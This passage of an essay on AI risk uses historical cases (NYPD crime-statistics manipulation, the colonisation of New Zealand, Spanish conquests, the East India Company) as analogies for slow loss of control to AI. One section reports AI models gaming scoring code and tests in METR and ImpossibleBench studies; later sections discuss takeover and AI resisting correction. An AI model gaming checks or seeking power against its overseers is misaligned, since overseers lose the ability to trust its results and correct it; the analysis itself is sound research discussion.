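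The survey's respondents were volunteers, and some of their "personal knowledge" could have come from colleagues. Officers can also legitimately change a report when the first version was wrong. But in an earlier survey, 78% of the 160 commanders who had served under CompStat and knew of such changes considered at least some of them unethical, according to Rutgers' review of *The Crime Numbers Game*.

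The most detailed evidence came from Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct who secretly recorded the daily roll calls for more than two years. On the tapes, supervisors told officers not to take a robbery report if the victim would not come back to the station. In October 2009 Schoolcraft took more than a dozen cases to the department's investigators. Three weeks later, senior officers had him dragged from home and held in a psychiatric ward for six days.

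The investigators confirmed 11 of 13 cases. They also found 46 other crimes that officers had kept out of the precinct's figures, intentionally or not. Of these, 25 had the wrong classification, 16 had missing reports and 5 had never reached the computer system. One victim said three men had beaten him and taken his wallet and phone, but the police recorded it as lost property. The department finished its report in June 2010 and kept it secret for nearly two years, until The Village Voice obtained it and published the findings in *The NYPD Tapes Confirmed*.

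The former prosecutors who wrote an outside review in 2013 called the department's auditing "robust", according to DNAinfo's *NYPD audit finds thousands of crimes were downgraded* (2013). But they also concluded that misclassification might have an appreciable effect on some crime rates, and that the 2009 total could be short by more than 2,000 grand larcenies. The officers they interviewed denied any pressure to manipulate reports. Eterno, a retired police captain, criticized the review because the interviews covered only four precincts, which the department had chosen (Morganteen, 2013).

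Clarke also gives a milder example than CompStat, academic publishing. Academics must "publish or perish", and the pressure to produce papers makes some research less valuable, but academics still do much important work and nobody has an obviously better system. Clarke does not say why the harm is smaller in academia. One plausible reason is that other researchers read the papers and often care about the quality of the work for its own sake, so some effort always goes to *u*.

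### AI systems that pass the test and miss its purpose

AI systems do something similar when software scores their work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) on a set of AI research tasks. One task was to write a fast program for a calculation, but the model found the answer that the scoring software had already worked out and returned that instead. On a broader set of tasks, METR found such behaviour in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%). METR thought the rate was higher on the research tasks because the model could see the full scoring code.

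In *ImpossibleBench* (October 2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by disregarding the instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version of the tasks.

These rates are for particular models from 2025, and the researchers chose or built some of the tasks in ways that made cheating easy, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. The range from 0.7% to 76% suggests that opportunity matters a great deal. The behaviour is closer to recording a robbery as lost property than to planting too much spruce, since the system raises the score without doing more of the work the score is meant to measure. None of this is slow harm yet. The researchers caught the cheating because they knew what an honest solution would look like,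 and knowing that becomes harder as AI takes on work that people cannot easily check.

### Can people repair a bad target?

One objection is that institutions notice bad targets and change them. YouTube's recommendation system at first maximised clicks, and the company later modified it to learn from what viewers said about the videos. This improved the recommendations without a ban on social media, which would be hard to impose. Similarly, a society that could not do without AI might still be able to correct it.

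Part of the reply is that the new target is also a proxy. A viewer's rating is a better guide than a click, but people can enjoy videos that do them no good. Clarke adds that human institutions have correctives, such as checks and balances and ordinary common sense, which AI systems pursuing simple targets may lack. People who tamper with a measure also tend to get caught, as they did in New York, because others can see roughly how an institution works, while machine-learning systems are harder to understand.

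Rohin Shah disputed this last point, arguing that replacing people one at a time should not make an institution more opaque, because researchers can inspect the inside of an AI system far more closely than they can inspect a brain. Another reader answered that it is easier to learn why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, because one can ask the editor. Clarke conceded that the slow scenario was closer to replacing individuals than to replacing whole institutions, but suspected that competition would push organisations towards designs that suit AI and are harder for people to follow. The disagreement is about how people will deploy AI, so the history of police statistics cannot settle it.

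That history shows that repairs can lapse. Washington's police adopted parts of CompStat from 2002. They had an independent unit that checked whether officers classified crimes correctly, but closed it in about 2013 and did not replace it. In July 2026 the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* described a "systemic breakdown" of controls between 2015 and 2025. Authorised users could change the classification of an approved report without alerting the officer who wrote it, and the division responsible for spotting risks had never examined whether crime reporting was accurate.

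Federal prosecutors, unlike the inspectors, tested whether the published figures were wrong. After reviewing nearly 6,000 reports, they concluded that misclassification had made crime look lower than it was, as Fox News' *DC police accused of manipulating crime stats* reported. They brought no charges. The finding came during a political fight over President Trump's takeover of the city's police, and House Oversight Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* maintained that crime really had fallen. The department has accepted the inspectors' recommendations and is building a new review unit, about thirteen years after it closed the old one.

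So a bad target can last a long time without becoming locked in. YouTube's recommender did nothing to stop the company from changing it. Schoolcraft's superiors were capable agents with careers to protect, and they did fight back. They could punish a whistleblower, but they did not control the newspapers or the researchers surveying retired officers.

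## Losing control through trade: the Māori and the British

Māori were the only people in New Zealand when the British navigator James Cook arrived in 1769, but by 1872 they were a minority in a British colony. For most of that time they lost control through trade, agreements and land sales, and the main war with the British came late. Unlike New York's police commanders, the British eventually controlled the government, the army and most of the land, which left Māori with few ways to reverse the loss.

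### Potatoes for muskets

Pool and Kukutai, in *Taupori Māori*, estimate that about 100,000 Māori lived in New Zealand in 1769. A newborn could expect to live about 30 years, much as in Western Europe. The evidence for the population figure is thin. According to the NZ Herald, a naturalist on Cook's second voyage suggested the same number after briefly visiting the lightly populated South Island, and other visitors' estimates for the 1820s ranged from 130,000 to over 500,000. Pool and Kukutai prefer the low figure because a much larger population would mean that Māori had arrived well before 1250, or had been far healthier than their skeletons suggest.

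Early trade did Māori a lot of good. Pigs and potatoes gave them a better diet, which made them less vulnerable to infection. Potatoes also changed warfare. According to Keane's *Musket wars*, ritual required men to grow the traditional sweet potato, but women and slaves could grow ordinary potatoes, which left men more time to fight.

The first muskets were old, unreliable and very expensive. In 1820 one cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs. Nor did they guarantee victory. In 1807 or 1808 the northern tribe Ngāpuhi took muskets into battle against Ngāti Whātua and lost to an ambush by men with traditional weapons. The balance changed in 1821, when the Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika returned from England, where he had met George IV. On the way back he had traded most of his presents in Sydney for 300 muskets, according to the page *Hongi Hika* on NZHistory, the government's history website.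 By 1823 he had defeated tribes around Auckland, Thames, Waikato and Rotorua.

Other tribes hurried to arm themselves. They grew extra food and prepared flax to pay for the guns, and put captives to work producing more. Te Papa, the national museum, notes in *War, migration, and change* that muskets also made their owners rely on Europeans for powder, lead and repairs. Hepburn-Roper (2022), in *Firearms on the fringe of empire*, used shipping records to show that traders exported over 18,000 muskets to New Zealand during the 1830s, roughly one for every four or five Māori.

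Keane estimates that about 20,000 people died in these Musket Wars or because of them. Pool and Kukutai's estimate of perhaps 700 war deaths a year between 1810 and 1840 gives almost the same total, but they put deaths from all causes at 4,000 a year. War therefore caused about one death in six, and diseases introduced from abroad, such as influenza and measles, did more to reduce the population.

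### The musket game

Clarke's explanation is that each tribe was better off if it traded for guns, whatever the others did. A simple game makes the reasoning explicit. Two tribes, A and B, each decide whether to buy muskets. The payoffs run from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's payoff first:

| | B does not buy | B buys |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not buy** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A buys** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

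If B does not buy arms, A gets 3 by not buying and 4 by buying, because it can then raid B. If B buys, A gets 1 by not buying and 2 by buying. A is better off buying whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both buy and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if neither had bought.

Tribes that deal with each other repeatedly may be able to do better. Suppose that each tribe stays unarmed until the other buys guns, and then arms permanently. If a tribe values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, keeping the peace is worth 3/(1 − δ) and arming first is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Peace is at least as good when δ is ½ or more, meaning that a tribe values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But each tribe must also be able to see what the other is buying, and a tribe caught unarmed must survive to respond. Neither condition was assured when a chief could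 come home from Sydney with hundreds of guns.

Restraint was possible where people trusted each other. In 1819 two branches of Ngāpuhi fought a battle with traditional weapons, although they had access to muskets, because they were close kin and wanted to avoid heavy losses. Elsewhere the arms race continued until almost every tribe had guns. By the time of the uneasy truces around 1830, some tribes had lost most of their people and others their lands.

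The game explains why tribes bought muskets better than it explains why they fought. NZHistory traces the start of the wars to the rivalry between Ngāpuhi and Ngāti Whātua. According to Aotearoa Books' description of a 2026 history by Matthew Wright, muskets were not numerous until the wars were well under way.

It also leaves out the British. Clarke writes that Māori sold land in exchange for guns and metal tools, and that the British used the land to increase their influence. But tribes usually paid for muskets with food and flax. The biggest land sales came in the 1840s and later, after the arms race had died down, and the Crown paid for them in cash. The muskets contributed to the loss of land less directly. NZHistory's *The Musket Wars* explains that thousands of people had fled their homes, which left ownership in dispute and large areas open to settlement. But Māori came out of these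 wars with guns and forts designed to withstand gunfire, so they were better prepared to fight the British than if nobody had bought muskets.

### A treaty in two languages

In 1840 about 2,000 Europeans lived in New Zealand, or one for every 40 Māori. The British government had been reluctant to annex the country, but more migrants were coming, some of them unruly. France also seemed interested, and a private firm, the New Zealand Company, was planning whole settlements. On 6 February 1840 the government's representative, William Hobson, and more than 40 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi.

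NZHistory puts the eventual number of chiefs at about 540, which matches Clarke's figure. Only 39 signed a sheet with the English text. The rest signed in Māori, and the two texts differ, as the Waitangi Tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti* sets out:

| Article | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Māori give up sovereignty | Māori grant *kawanatanga*, or governance |
| 2 | Māori keep possession of their lands, forests and fisheries; only the Crown may buy land from them | Tribes keep *rangatiratanga*, their chiefly authority, over lands and treasures; chiefs agree to sell land to the Queen at agreed prices |
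| 3 | Māori receive royal protection and full citizenship | Māori receive the same rights and duties as the people of England |

Māori knew the word *kawanatanga* from the New Testament, where it described the office of men like Pontius Pilate, and from the governor of New South Wales. They had no reason to think it covered their own authority over their tribes. The Waitangi Tribunal, a standing commission that investigates breaches of the Treaty, concluded in *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) that Britain had intended to acquire the power to make law for everyone. Hobson did not explain this to the chiefs. He told them Britain wanted to control its own subjects and so protect Māori. Not every expert accepts the Tribunal's conclusion.

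Clarke cites the Treaty as evidence of genuine ambiguity, because the chiefs knew that it would bring more settlers and signed anyway. This is partly fair, since with 40 Māori to every settler, an agreement to let a governor deal with troublesome Europeans could have looked like a good bargain. But if the Tribunal is right, much of the ambiguity arose because the British did not say what they wanted. That would be closer to deception than to an honest disagreement over whether the arrangement was good.

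### Selling the land

The Crown's exclusive right to buy land was meant partly to protect Māori from private speculators, but it also left sellers with only one buyer. Boast notes in *Te tango whenua* that, as some historians have observed, the government could buy cheaply, resell to settlers at a higher price and use the profit to bring in more immigrants. Those immigrants increased the demand for land. Between 1840 and 1865 the Crown bought about two-thirds of the country in this way.

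Donald McLean, the official in charge of the purchases, persuaded many chiefs to accept low prices by arguing that British settlement would make them better off. People who signed the early deeds often believed they were entering a lasting relationship that would benefit both sides, according to UNESCO Memory of the World's *Crown Purchase Deeds* (2020). In districts such as Hawke's Bay, where few people had experience of buying and selling land, Boast thinks Māori understood very little of what a sale meant.

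Clarke's example is an 1848 purchase in which the British supposedly acquired over 30% of New Zealand for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. This is Kemp's Deed, under which the South Island tribe Ngāi Tahu sold most of its remaining land. According to Christchurch Art Gallery, the Crown thought it was buying 20 million acres, which would be almost a third of the country. But nobody had defined the boundaries properly. Ngāi Tahu's *Kemp’s Deed, 1848* (2017) gives the area as 13,551,400 acres, about a fifth of the country. The price was £2,000. According to Te Karaka's *Whāia te ara o te Kareao* (2025), a column in the tribe's magazine, this was one of ten large purchases in which Crown officials offered very little money, put the sellers under time pressure and described the boundaries ambiguously.

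Clarke may have overstated the area, but this hardly affects the argument, because even on the smaller estimate the Crown paid one penny for every 28 acres. The Crown had promised ample reserves for the tribe's present and future needs, but it set aside 6,359 acres, less than one acre for every 2,000 it bought.

The sale also illustrates the collective action problem better than the musket trade does. A group that refuses to sell its land may lose it without being paid if a rival can sell it instead. Ngāti Toa had conquered parts of the South Island from Ngāi Tahu in the Musket Wars, and in 1847 the Crown bought a large area of Ngāi Tahu land from Ngāti Toa. Ngāi Tahu then felt compelled to sign Kemp's Deed to confirm their authority over what was left.

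The numbers for the whole period come mostly from Pool and Kukutai. The last land figure is from the government website Tupu.nz.

| Date | Māori population | Settlers to Māori | Land in Māori ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1769 | About 100,000 | No settlers | All |
| 1840 | 70,000–90,000 | 1 to 40 | Most |
| About 1860 | About 60,000 | 1 to 1 | 35% |
| 1896–1920 | 42,000 in 1896, then rising | More than 9 to 1 | About 8% by 1920 |

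New Zealand Wars' *Declining Māori Population* gives a higher Māori population for 1840, between 90,000 and 100,000, but agrees that settlers equalled Māori in number in about 1859. Land loss also shortened lives, because child mortality rose sharply wherever Māori lost land and took decades to fall again. By the 1880s, life expectancy at birth was little more than 20 years for Māori girls, lower than before Europeans came, and more than 55 for settlers' daughters.

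### War and confiscation

Māori did try to solve the collective action problem. In 1858 several North Island tribes chose Te Wherowhero, who had led Waikato in the Musket Wars, as the first Māori King, largely to unite the tribes and stop further land sales. The musket game does not include this kind of joint refusal.

Just before it invaded Waikato in July 1863, the government ordered Māori living near the frontier to swear allegiance to the Queen and hand over their weapons, or forfeit the land that the Treaty had guaranteed them. Governor George Grey and his ministers had already planned the confiscations and were recruiting soldiers by promising them a share of the land, according to the Waitangi Treaty Grounds' *NZ Settlements Act 1863*. The New Zealand Settlements Act, passed later that year, allowed the government to confiscate the land of tribes it judged to be in rebellion. Waikato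 tribes lost almost all their land, and the government also took land from tribes that had stayed neutral or fought on its side, according to NZHistory.

James FitzGerald, a member of parliament, called the Act an "enormous crime", but two years later, as Native Minister, he carried out some of the largest confiscations. Meeting Place's *Raupatu and Remembrance* (2019) puts the total land confiscated at more than 3.4 million acres.

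NZHistory's *New Zealand's 19th-century wars* estimates that the wars between the Crown and Māori caused about 3,000 casualties, most of them Māori. That is far fewer than in the Musket Wars. Some Māori fought alongside the colonists, often to avenge past wrongs by other tribes.

Clarke presents confiscation and war as the point at which the British turned from trade to opposition. Both were decisive in Waikato, but across the country Māori lost much more land through purchases, made before and after the war, than through confiscation. From 1865 a new Native Land Court turned tribal land into individual titles that the owners could sell. At first a title could name at most ten owners, who could legally sell land that belonged to many more people. Surveys alone could cost a fifth or a quarter of what a block was worth. Using the court was voluntary in theory, but nearly all the remaining Māori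 land went through it. Between 1870 and 1928 the Crown acquired about 4 million hectares in the North Island, nearly three times the area it had confiscated under the 1863 Act.

### Why the case resembles slow loss of control to AI

Clarke considers the colonisation of New Zealand "a fairly close analogy" to Christiano's slow scenario. Rohin Shah calls it a "surprisingly good fit" and writes that he would expect this sort of failure to happen in much the same way.

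The Māori case resembles Christiano's story in how the relationship changed. At first the British wanted things that Māori were willing to supply, so both sides gained. Each tribe had reasons to trade even if trade weakened Māori as a whole, and there was no obvious moment to stop. By the time the British were strong enough to pursue their goals at Māori expense, they were established and much harder to stop. In Christiano's story, people similarly hand work to AI because it helps them, and the conflict appears later, when AI runs much of the economy. The outcome is similar too. Māori survived, but Clarke describes their values as one of many influences on New Zealand's future, and not a particularly strong one.

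The case therefore helps show why years of helpful behaviour from an AI, which people often find reassuring, would not prove that it shares its users' goals. The British were useful trading partners to the Māori for decades, but their behaviour in 1820, when they needed Māori food and goodwill, was a poor guide to what they would do in 1863.

The case is weaker as evidence that AI will come to want something people cannot spare. Settlers wanted farmland from the beginning, and it was limited. Whether an AI would need what people have depends on its goals.

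### Conquest in a few years

Clarke got the idea from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had studied much faster conquests, and looked for a case in which people lost influence more gradually. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argued that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes take over a large part of the world within a few years:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and had defeated the Aztec empire of several million people by 1521.
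- Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage at a meeting. Spanish control was complete by 1572.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, although some of his opponents had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of this. He suspects the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience of conquest and the people they attacked did not. Pizarro's plan, for instance, closely resembled what Cortés had done. An AI with a similar advantage would not need miraculous technology. It might begin by advising one human faction against the others and end up as the real ruler.

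Matthew Barnett and others objected that disease was the main reason for the conquests. Before Pizarro arrived, smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir, setting off a civil war. It also devastated the Aztec command. Where local people had resistance to the same diseases, as in Africa, Europeans made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that even a 90% loss of population would have left the Spanish heavily outnumbered. He briefly limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but dropped the limit after reading three long histories.

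Much of the disagreement is about what happens to a state that loses 90% of its people. Kokotajlo calculates as if the survivors keep roughly a tenth of the state's strength. Barnett thought that such a state, having lost its leaders too, largely stops working, so a few hundred organised soldiers might be enough to conquer it. Barnett's view seems more plausible for the Inca, whose empire was already in a civil war, but it doesn't explain the Portuguese ports.

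The Spanish also had many local allies. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés led about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so the Spanish made up about 1% of their own side. The Aztec empire was fairly new and widely hated. Calling this a conquest by 500 men is misleading, though the Spanish did later betray their allies and rule over them. The allies may be the most worrying part of the story for AI, because they suggest that people could help a newcomer gain power in order to defeat an old enemy.

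Disease mattered in New Zealand too, but less decisively. In 1896 there were 42,000 Māori, and settlers outnumbered them by more than nine to one, so there were at least 378,000 settlers. Even if there had still been 100,000 Māori, they would have been no more than about a fifth of the population. Disease made settlers the majority sooner, but immigration would have done so anyway.

Kokotajlo argued that speed should be measured by how quickly people lose the chance to drive the invaders out, even if much of the harm comes later. By this measure, the loss of control in New Zealand was not very slow. In 1840 Māori could probably have expelled the settlers already there, though Britain might have sent more. Twenty years later there were as many settlers as Māori, and 65% of the land had changed hands. The whole process took a century, but Māori may have been able to change its outcome for only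 about a fifth of that time.

### Does lock-in need an opponent that seeks power?

One of Clarke's critics argues that the slow scenario can end in permanent catastrophe only if the AI seeks power, meaning that it tries to gain and keep control of resources and decisions. Bad incentives and honest disagreement may delay a correction, but if nothing resists the correction, there is no reason they should be harder to overcome in several hundred years than now. Captured regulators are mainly a problem of people with bad aims. Dependency keeps AI in use, but the AI need not stay faulty if people can still find and fix its faults. The critic concludes that the situation becomes permanent only if an AI that wants to keep its influence opposes correction. Another participant in the discussion agreed that this is the main way such a failure would become permanent.

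The New Zealand case largely supports the critic's view. The diseases had no aims, and the Sydney gun traders wanted flax and pork, but the Crown sought sovereignty in 1840 and in 1863 invaded Waikato, where Māori had organised to stop selling land. Without that invasion, the King movement might have kept a large part of the North Island in Māori hands. The British also had an empire that could replace lost soldiers and supply a steady stream of migrants. A defeat in Waikato would not have ended British power, and Māori had little influence over voters or ministers in London.

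Unlike the British settlers, AI has no homeland to send reinforcements. At first it will depend on data centres and power stations that people own, and people can stop supplying them. But the companies and governments that profit from an AI might defend it much as London defended the colony, and AI systems can multiply far faster than settlers could sail to New Zealand. Whether these advantages would make up for the lack of an empire depends on how many people want to keep the systems running.

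The critic's argument also fits this case only if power-seeking is defined broadly. Most settlers wanted farms rather than power over anyone, and they supported governments that would get them land. Together they resisted any large return of land as firmly as a single ruler seeking domination might have. Many AI systems with limited goals could resist in the same way if each needed resources that people wanted back. If their goals required no such resources, as with Clarke's imagined police system that only minimises the day's complaints, the New Zealand case would give little reason to expect them to resist.

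### What Māori recovered

Māori have recovered some of what they lost. Their population began to grow again from about 1900, helped by health programmes run in their communities by Māori doctors such as Māui Pōmare and Peter Buck. In 1975, after a long history of petitions and protests, the government set up the Waitangi Tribunal, which from 1985 could hear claims going back to 1840. Boast notes that some tribes have had land returned, especially important places such as burial grounds. Ngāi Tahu reached a settlement in 1998 over the reserves that the Crown had failed to provide. Written promises in the old deeds of sale have helped tribes prove their claims.

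This is an exception to lock-in, but it took more than a century and needed the majority's agreement. Māori could appeal to a treaty that the other side had signed and to a sense of justice that many of its people shared. An AI might recognise no such obligation. The settlements also have not restored what Māori had in 1840. The Waitangi Tribunal found that the Crown's conduct in Northland between 1840 and 1900 had breached the Treaty and caused "severe and lasting prejudice" (*Tribunal releases report on Te Paparahi o Te Raki inquiry*, 2022). In a further report in December 2025, it recommended a law requiring local authorities to make partnership agreements with Māori (Te Ao Māori News, *Tribunal Crown governance denied Te Raki Māori authority guaranteed by Te Tiriti*, 2025). The government does not have to follow the recommendation.

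## An agent its overseers could not restrain: the East India Company

The British state created the East India Company and could change its powers by law, but still needed 85 years, from 1773 to 1858, to take full control of it. People who build AI will also start out in charge of it, whereas Māori and the mammoths were never in charge of the newcomers who harmed them. The Company is therefore a better guide than settler colonisation to whether starting out in charge of AI is enough to restrain it.

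### From trading posts to taxes

On 31 December 1600 Elizabeth I granted the East India Company, a group of London merchants, a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Later monarchs widened its powers, allowing it to make war on non-Christian rulers from 1661 and to mint coins from 1677. But for about 150 years it held little in India beyond fortified trading posts. In the 1680s it fought the Mughal empire, which ruled most of India, and lost.

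By the 1750s the empire was breaking up. Bengal, one of its richest provinces, had become practically independent under a ruler called the nawab. In 1756 the nawab captured the Company's base at Calcutta. Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook the town and then plotted with local bankers and with Mir Jafar, a commander in the nawab's army. At the battle of Plassey in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000, but Mir Jafar kept much of the nawab's army out of the fight. Mir Jafar became nawab and owed his position to the Company. The victory brought the Company £2.5 million and Clive £234,000.

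A later nawab went to war because Company employees refused to pay customs duties on their private trade. He and the Mughal emperor lost to the Company's army in 1764. The following year the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, where 20 to 30 million people lived.

Clive expected these taxes to leave a surplus of £1.65 million a year. The Company had been buying Indian cloth largely with silver from Europe, but could now buy it with Indian taxes. The taxes also paid for soldiers, most of them Indian, who conquered more land to tax. The army grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to about 154,000 in 1805, doubling roughly every 14 years. At its peak it had more than 200,000 soldiers, twice as many as Britain's own army, according to a Common Dreams summary of an August 2026 essay by William Dalrymple, a historian of the Company.

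### Orders from six months away

A letter between Calcutta and London usually took about six months. If an officer in Bengal did something the directors disliked, he might have won a war by the time their reply reached him about a year later.

The Company's directors wanted a modest trading post in Bengal and no part in local politics. But the Company's council in Madras, which gave Clive his orders, had suggested working with the nawab's discontented rivals. Clive is the standard example of an officer who ignored instructions, and he did go further than the council had planned, but the directors had also lost control of the council above him.

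Distance mattered more because the rewards for disobedience were so large. An officer stood to gain from breaking the rules whenever the expected reward was greater than the loss from punishment multiplied by the probability of being punished. The directors could dismiss him, which would deprive him of roughly the rest of his career's earnings, but Plassey raised the possible reward to a fortune. Punishment was also unlikely. When the House of Commons investigated Clive in 1773, it found that he had taken £234,000, and then resolved that he had done his country great service.

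### The famine of 1770

Harvests were poor in 1768, the rains failed in 1769, and by 1770 people were starving across Bengal and Bihar. Estimates of the death toll range from 1 million to 10 million. The Environment & SocietyPortal gives as many as 10 million, a third of the population, and Borah's *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70* also gives about 10 million.

The high estimate of 10 million deaths depends on a guess made at the time. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, reported that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, and the estimate applies that share to a population of 30 million. But nobody took a census of Bengal until 1872. If the population was 20 million, a third would be fewer than 7 million deaths, and Hastings could easily have been wrong about the share. Even the lowest estimate is about 50 times the number who died in New Zealand's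 Musket Wars.

The Company did not cause the drought. The dispute is about how many of the dead a better government would have saved. In the Company's defence, it took Bengal's taxes while the nawab's officials still handled most other government business. Officials also tried to stop merchants from hoarding grain or sending it out of the province, though they spent very little on relief. Critics at the time accused Company employees of profiting from the price of rice.

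The most serious charge, about taxes, comes from the Company's own governor, Hastings. He told the directors in November 1772 that net tax collections in 1771 had been higher than in 1768, before the famine. With so many people dead and so much land uncultivated, they should have fallen steeply. Hastings explained that the revenue had been "violently kept up to its former standard" by officials. In some places, survivors had to pay the taxes of neighbours who had died.

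Roy (2016), in *Were Indian Famines ‘Natural’ Or ‘Manmade’?*, argues that mainly geographical accounts of Indian famines understate the state's role and mainly political ones overstate it. Roy adds that nineteenth-century governments often knew too little to respond well. Ignorance may also excuse some of the failure to provide relief in 1770, but it is a poor excuse for the taxes, because the people collecting them could see the empty villages. No one can say how many deaths the taxes caused, but they almost certainly made the famine worse.

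Like the timber tables and crime figures, revenue could look normal despite a disaster, as it did in 1771. But the directors had also received letters about the starvation, so they needed a reason to put the people of Bengal ahead of revenue more than they needed a better measure.

### Five attempts at control

Parliament passed five main Acts to control the Company:

| Year | What the Act changed | What it left unsolved |
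|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Put a governor-general and four councillors in charge of Bengal, created a supreme court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their letters from India | Ministers could read the letters but not give orders, and the council could outvote the governor-general |
| 1784 | Gave a government Board of Control power over the Company's political, military and tax affairs | The directors still chose most of the staff, and orders still took months to arrive |
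| 1813 | Ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India, except in tea | The Company kept its army, its taxes and its monopoly on trade with China |
| 1833 | Ended the Company's remaining trade | The Company went on governing India, and Indian taxes paid its shareholders' dividends |
| 1858 | Transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown | Indians still had no say in who governed them |

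The 1773 Act made Hastings the first governor-general, but three of the four councillors overruled him for about two years. The Act gave him only vague authority over the Company's governments in Bombay and Madras, and the Bombay government soon started a war with the Marathas, the strongest power in western India.

The 1784 Act was much stronger on paper. It declared that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". But Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, conquered more of India than anyone before him. The directors, alarmed by the cost, secured his recall. This could prevent further wars, but the Company kept the land he had conquered.

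*Come smantellare la più grande azienda del mondo* (Dalrymple, 2026), the Italian version of the essay, says that a private company rather than a nation conquered India between 1756 and 1803. This fairly describes Plassey but is less accurate for the later wars, because the ministers who oversaw the Company through the Board of Control shared responsibility after 1784 and had backed some of the fighting by Wellesley's time.

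Parliament also tried to punish individuals. In February 1788 the House of Lords began to try Hastings, by then retired, for corruption and cruelty in India. Dalrymple quotes Edward Thurlow, who presided, as saying that corporations have no bodies to punish and no souls to condemn, and so do as they like. The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795.

In 1857 much of the Company's largest army rebelled, and the rebellion spread across northern India. The British government feared that the Company's greed would cost Britain its most valuable colony, so in 1858 it gained real control by taking over the Company's territory and soldiers. The Company closed in 1874.

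This was a success for Parliament, but Indians did not necessarily benefit. According to Dalrymple, opium and other drugs provided about a sixth of British India's revenue after 1860, so the Crown carried on one of the Company's worst businesses. An overseer who regains control of a harmful agent may keep using it the same way if the overseer profits and someone else suffers.

### Shareholders in Parliament

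Parliament was slow to act partly because many of its members made money from the Company. Dalrymple says that about 40% of MPs owned Company stock, and that more than a fifth of the Company's directors sat in Parliament at some point. Employees who came home rich also bought seats.

The Treasury had a financial interest in the Company too. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year in return for keeping its new Indian revenues, so any reform that cut those revenues would have cost the government money.

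In 1772 the Company ran out of cash. It had paid high dividends because it expected tax revenue from Bengal, but it spent much of that revenue on wars, and unsold tea piled up in its warehouses. Because of a banking crisis that summer, it could not borrow enough privately. Borah argues that the famine led to the banking crisis, though most accounts start with the failure of a London bank whose partner had been speculating in Company stock.

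Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million in 1773, and ministers used the leverage this gave them to pass the Regulating Act that year. But the loan also weakened oversight, because the government would be repaid only if the Company kept earning. In the same year Parliament helped the Company sell surplus tea in America, which led to the Boston Tea Party.

An attempt at tougher control failed ten years later. Charles James Fox's India Bill would have handed the Company to commissioners named by Parliament. The Company campaigned against it, George III let the Lords know he would treat anyone who voted for it as an enemy, and the government fell. William Pitt, the next prime minister, consulted the Company before drafting the milder Act of 1784.

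This was regulatory capture, but it had limits. The Company lost its Indian monopoly in 1813 because merchants and manufacturers in other British cities, who also had MPs, wanted a share of the trade. Pressure from these rivals restrained the Company's trade more than concern for Indians had.

From 1793, the Company's charter had to be renewed every twenty years, which gave Parliament a regular opportunity to restrain the Company. But an expiry date is a weak control if ending the arrangement would do the overseer too much harm. Parliament renewed the charter in 1793, 1813, 1833 and 1853, and the 1833 Act guaranteed shareholders a dividend of 10.5%, about £630,000 a year.

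### Corporations as slow AI

Some writers make a much broader comparison and treat every corporation as a kind of AI. In his December 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, the science fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. They have goals and act on them, and they can replace any of the people inside them. Whatever its official purpose, a company also has to bring in revenue, or it will go bankrupt or fall to a bigger rival. It usually does this by pursuing that purpose, but sometimes it changes its surroundings instead. Stross's example is the car industry, which lobbied for laws and roads that suited cars at the expense of buses and trams.

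Ted Chiang, also a science fiction writer, used the comparison to dismiss fears about AI in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (December 2017). He discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that an AI could be so clever yet never consider whether its plan was a good idea, then realised that corporations already behave this way. Their managers may be capable of such reflection, but the market does not reward them for it. Chiang concluded that technology executives had imagined a monster in their own image, and that the real danger was the concentration of power in companies such as Google.

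Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) accepts Chiang's comparison of corporations to superintelligent AI but rejects the conclusion he draws from it. Facebook consists of people who know that offline friendships are valuable, but it has no incentive to act on what they know, and a future AI could be in the same position. The resemblance is no reason to think that such an AI is impossible or safe. Stars resemble fusion power plants, but nobody argues that stars are the real fusion plants and so man-made ones can't exist. Some readers replied that Chiang was writing about capitalism and only using AI as an illustration. That is mostly right, but Chiang also wrote that fears of AI do not reflect a real threat, and the comparison cannot establish that.

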